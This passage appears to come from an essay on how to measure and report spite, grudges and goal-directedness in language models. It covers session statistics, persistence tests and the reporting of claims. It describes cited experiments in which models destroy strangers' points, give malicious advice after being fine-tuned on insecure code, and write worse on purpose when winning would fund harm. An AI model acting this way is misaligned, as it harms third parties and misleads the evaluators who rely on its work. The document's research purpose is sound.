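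"Similar conditions" can also be narrow. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) defines a model's preference for a harmful option as the probability that it expresses that preference, averaged over variants of the prompt within one method of asking. The paper never averages across methods, because it studies how the preference changes with the method, so each "preference" it reports is a rate for one way of asking.

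A rate measured in calm conditions can miss a tendency. Macé and colleagues describe agents that learn to cooperate in training because each would punish a betrayal forever. Since no agent betrays another, the punishment never happens, and training never corrects its harshness. A test among cooperative players would find no retaliation, but the first betrayal could set it off endlessly.

### A thousand harms without a plan

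Suppose a model much milder than the first destroys a stranger's points in 1 session out of 1,000, and nothing connects its sessions. Over a million sessions, we would expect 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 destructive acts. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, so the total will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of million-session batches.

At 50 points each, the strangers lose about 50,000 points, whether or not the model ever wanted anything for longer than a minute. The company may also have no warning, because a test of 200 sessions has an 82% chance of finding no destruction (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). The test would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

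If the sessions are correlated, the total becomes much harder to predict. For n sessions with a rate p and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the total is:

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 1,001. The variance is then about 1,000,000, so the standard deviation is about 1,000 instead of 32. The expected total is still 1,000.

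Even a correlation of 0.001 between sessions can matter, because a million sessions contain about 500 billion pairs and the small effects add up. Even for a single pair, learning that one session ended in harm raises the chance that the other did from 0.001 to about 0.002.

Shared memory can easily produce a correlation of this size. Suppose the model runs a million sessions a day, all reading the same file of notes. On half the days, the file contains a note that strangers are rivals, and the model destroys points at a rate of 0.002. On the other days, the note is missing and the rate is zero. The average rate is still 0.001, but the daily total is either about 2,000 or zero, which gives a standard deviation of about 1,000.

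The same average and standard deviation can also hide rare days with far more cases. If the rate is 0.0009 on 99 days out of 100 and 0.0109 on the remaining day, the total is usually about 900 but occasionally about 10,900. A company that had prepared for 2,000 cases would then face more than five times as many.

The note in the file needn't express any hostility. A note with the false claim that destroying points earns a bonus could have the same effect, as could a new system prompt or a software update that reaches every session at once. So a correlation doesn't prove that the model has a motive, or even a memory. All the sessions also share the same weights, but the weights don't create a correlation as long as they keep the rate fixed. Once we know that rate, we can't predict the next session any better by knowing the result of the last one.

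A lasting motive makes the most difference when the harm takes several sessions to carry out. Suppose ruining a stranger requires three steps in three separate sessions, and the model takes each step independently with probability 0.001. The chance that it takes all three is one in a billion, so we would expect 0.001 cases among a million strangers. If instead a model that takes the first step keeps its aim and has a 90% chance of taking each later step, we would expect it to ruin about 810 of the million strangers (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9).

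However, if the first step leaves something behind, such as a half-written complaint about the stranger, the model may finish it in a later session because it is there. Several sessions can then together cause one large harm, even if no motive connects them.

### Steering back to a target

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that wanting shows in how a system responds to obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to describe it as having a goal if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system.

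He expects this kind of wanting to come with the ability to do long, difficult tasks. Such tasks involve setbacks, and a system that took up a new target after each one would seldom reach its original target. That target may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution favoured people who had many children, but people ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and they invented birth control.

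But a system can do all this steering within one episode. A chess program, one of Soares's own examples, works its way back towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, but it doesn't pursue that goal after the game ends. A language model can also get its target from the prompt. If the experimenter asks it to make a stranger lose, it may suggest a second method when the first fails, and it may be just as resourceful when asked to make the stranger win.

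Soares says that a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles, so success in a single run isn't enough. A stateless model could meet this standard across many fresh sessions. But it couldn't continue in session 13 what it had begun in session 12 unless someone or something gave it a record of the work.

### Blocking, delaying and checking for dependence

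If an experimenter blocks the model's usual means of doing harm, as in the earlier test with the broken "destroy" command, and the model never finds another way, it may lack the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests its agent's abilities before changing its surroundings, because repeated failure can reflect limited ability instead of the absence of a goal. In the money game, the experimenter could first break a "give" command and ask the model to find another way to help the stranger. If the model succeeds but never finds an equally easy way to hurt him, lack of ability is a poor explanation for that failure.

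To find out whether the aim lasts, she can block every means of harm in session 12 and offer a new one in session 13, with the same stranger. Suppose the model normally harms 30% of strangers. If it harms 30% of those it was unable to harm the day before, there is no sign that it carried an aim over. If the rate rises to 55%, something from session 12 probably affected session 13. A stateless model can't show this rise unless the new prompt reveals what happened, even if it has a standing desire to harm strangers.

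She can also delay the harm. The model gives up 5 points now, and the stranger loses 50 next week, after the session has ended. A model that only wants to see "points destroyed" on the screen has no reason to give up the points. One that does may care about what happens after the session, but this doesn't show that it will go on caring. Similarly, a man who writes a vindictive will cares about what happens after his death, but he may forget about it the same day.

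A better test of persistence lets the model choose between destroying 10 points now and leaving the stranger alone so that it can destroy 50 in a later session. An agent with memory could write itself a reminder, and even a stateless model might wait if it expected a later session with the same weights to destroy the 50. The experimenter therefore has to check the later sessions. If the model destroys the 50 points in 90% of the sessions that follow a decision to wait, and in 30% of those that don't, it has probably carried out a plan. The experimenter should also make sure that the same kinds of stranger appear in both groups.

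The same game can be used to check whether acts depend on earlier runs. If the first model's 60 acts fell randomly among its 200 sessions, we would expect about 18 pairs of neighbouring sessions in which it destroyed the points both times, with a standard deviation of about 3. If there were 30 such pairs, something would probably be linking the sessions, perhaps a leftover file or a change in the software halfway through. To find out whether earlier runs are responsible, the experimenter has to choose at random which sessions can read a record of them, as in the test with models A and B.

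Dependence on earlier runs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a motive. An agent may destroy more points simply because it has noted that nobody stops it. A stateless model may find ingenious ways to hurt every new stranger, even though its sessions are independent. The evidence for a grudge would be much stronger if an agent that remembered Robin's attack found another way to hurt Robin when a command failed, passed up small chances to do harm for larger ones, and left Sam alone.

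*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either a model's behaviour or its internal states. On this view, tests of either kind measure only how well a formal model fits the system. Even so, the company has good reason to prefer a description that correctly predicted the lies after the command broke. The objection is stronger when two descriptions predict everything equally well, because the tests then give no reason to choose the one that mentions a goal.

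### Does spite have to last?

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé and colleagues define spitefulness in a way that requires the motive to be present only "under some conditions", so the desire doesn't have to last. It could begin whenever those conditions arise and end when the conditions do. A stateless model that formed a new wish to hurt each stranger would therefore count as spiteful.

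Macé and colleagues' reason for concentrating on spite does depend on something lasting. They expect preferences to be "stickier" than other aspects of an agent's behaviour, because agents generally try to preserve what they want. If developers made an AI less spiteful early on, the benefit might continue even if they failed to give it the right goals overall. An agent has little opportunity to preserve a wish that ends with the session. A stateless model's tendency to form such wishes may be just as durable, but only because developers keep the weights unchanged.

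One way Macé and colleagues think training could produce spite is as a commitment device. Others may give in to an agent they expect to fight even when fighting would hurt it. A reader of their post objected that spite used in this way is a means to an end and so can't be intrinsic. But the reason training favours a motive can differ from what the agent wants. Vengefulness may have evolved in people because it deters attackers, yet in laboratory games people also take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again.

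One possible way to distinguish vengefulness from deterrence is to see whether an agent still punishes when nobody will ever learn of it. An agent that punishes only to deter should stop, while one that values the offender's suffering should continue. The difference can appear within one session, so the test doesn't show how long either motive lasts.

*Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor, 2024) gave the center a definition that is easier to test. A system has a preference for an outcome if, in a wide range of contexts, it chooses actions that it believes will make the outcome more likely. Spite is a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, and vengefulness is spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it. A single hostile wish isn't enough, because the choices have to recur across contexts, including ones unlike the system's training. The definition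 also excludes a mere habit of choosing "destroy", but it doesn't require the system to remember one context in the next.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since replaced that agenda with its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026), which calls spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness "propensities" and treats a persona as a collection of propensities that tend to occur together. The new agenda still refers to motives, since it also mentions "traits that motivate an agent to create harm".

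Thinking in terms of personas also lets us predict that a model with one malicious trait will have others. A comment on the post by Macé and colleagues cites a study of 1,261 people in which spitefulness correlated with psychopathy (.74) and sadism (.59). Models might not follow the human pattern, but something similar can happen. In an experiment summarised on Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, though they sometimes behaved well. Harmful behaviour can therefore spread to new situations without any evidence of a plan connecting them.

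So far, little evidence has been published about how spite might arise in training. Cook (2025), in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, reports that the center had investigated whether training models on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, makes them spiteful more generally. The center had not published the results at the time.

### How to report what a model did

Researchers who report on a model can avoid much of this confusion by stating which kind of claim they are making. The examples below use invented results.

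| Claim | Suggested wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | "With no system prompt, the model destroyed a harmless stranger's points in 60 of 200 fresh sessions." | A count and a description of the conditions |
| Standing desire | "In fresh sessions of 20 different tasks, the model favoured strangers' losses, changed its methods when we blocked one, and gave up resources it needed. We infer a standing desire for strangers to lose." | Varied tasks, blocked means, real costs and checks for simpler explanations |
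| Grudge | "After Robin attacked it, the agent kept trying to make Robin lose in later sessions, but treated similar players normally. It stopped when we removed its record of the attack." | A particular target, a past injury, effort over several sessions and a comparison without the record |

A researcher who finds a hostile aim within one session can say, "In this session, the model tried to make the stranger lose." This claim about motive doesn't imply that the motive existed the day before.

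Ramamoorthy and colleagues call one exchange "spite-driven" because Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score. They also say that it put its relative position ahead of its own total, which suggests that it wanted to finish ahead. It would be more cautious to say only that the model made this sacrifice in one game, apparently to do better than its opponent. One exchange doesn't establish how often the model would do this, let alone that it has a standing desire.

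In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers altered models' activations to represent pain and found that the models chose harmful buttons more often. The models chose the harmful button 55% of the time when it was labelled as relieving their pain and 73% when it was labelled as only resetting their internal state, which suggests that they weren't accepting the harm to get relief. They also named the harmful button whichever question the researchers asked. The researchers therefore don't interpret these choices as an explicit preference for harm, and they leave that question to a separate experiment.

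Averages need the same care. Zhou and Ackerman found that models generally wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, but the effect varied with the task. Judges preferred the entry with the harmful prize in 29.9% of comparisons for grant summaries and 46.9% for failure reports. The 95% interval for failure reports is 39.7% to 54.7%, which includes 50%, so that result could be due to chance. There is therefore better evidence that the models wrote worse grant summaries when the prize was harmful than that they hold back whenever their work would do harm.

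For an agent with memory, the report should also name the model version, the system prompt and the files the agent could read, because the claim may stop being true when any of them changes.
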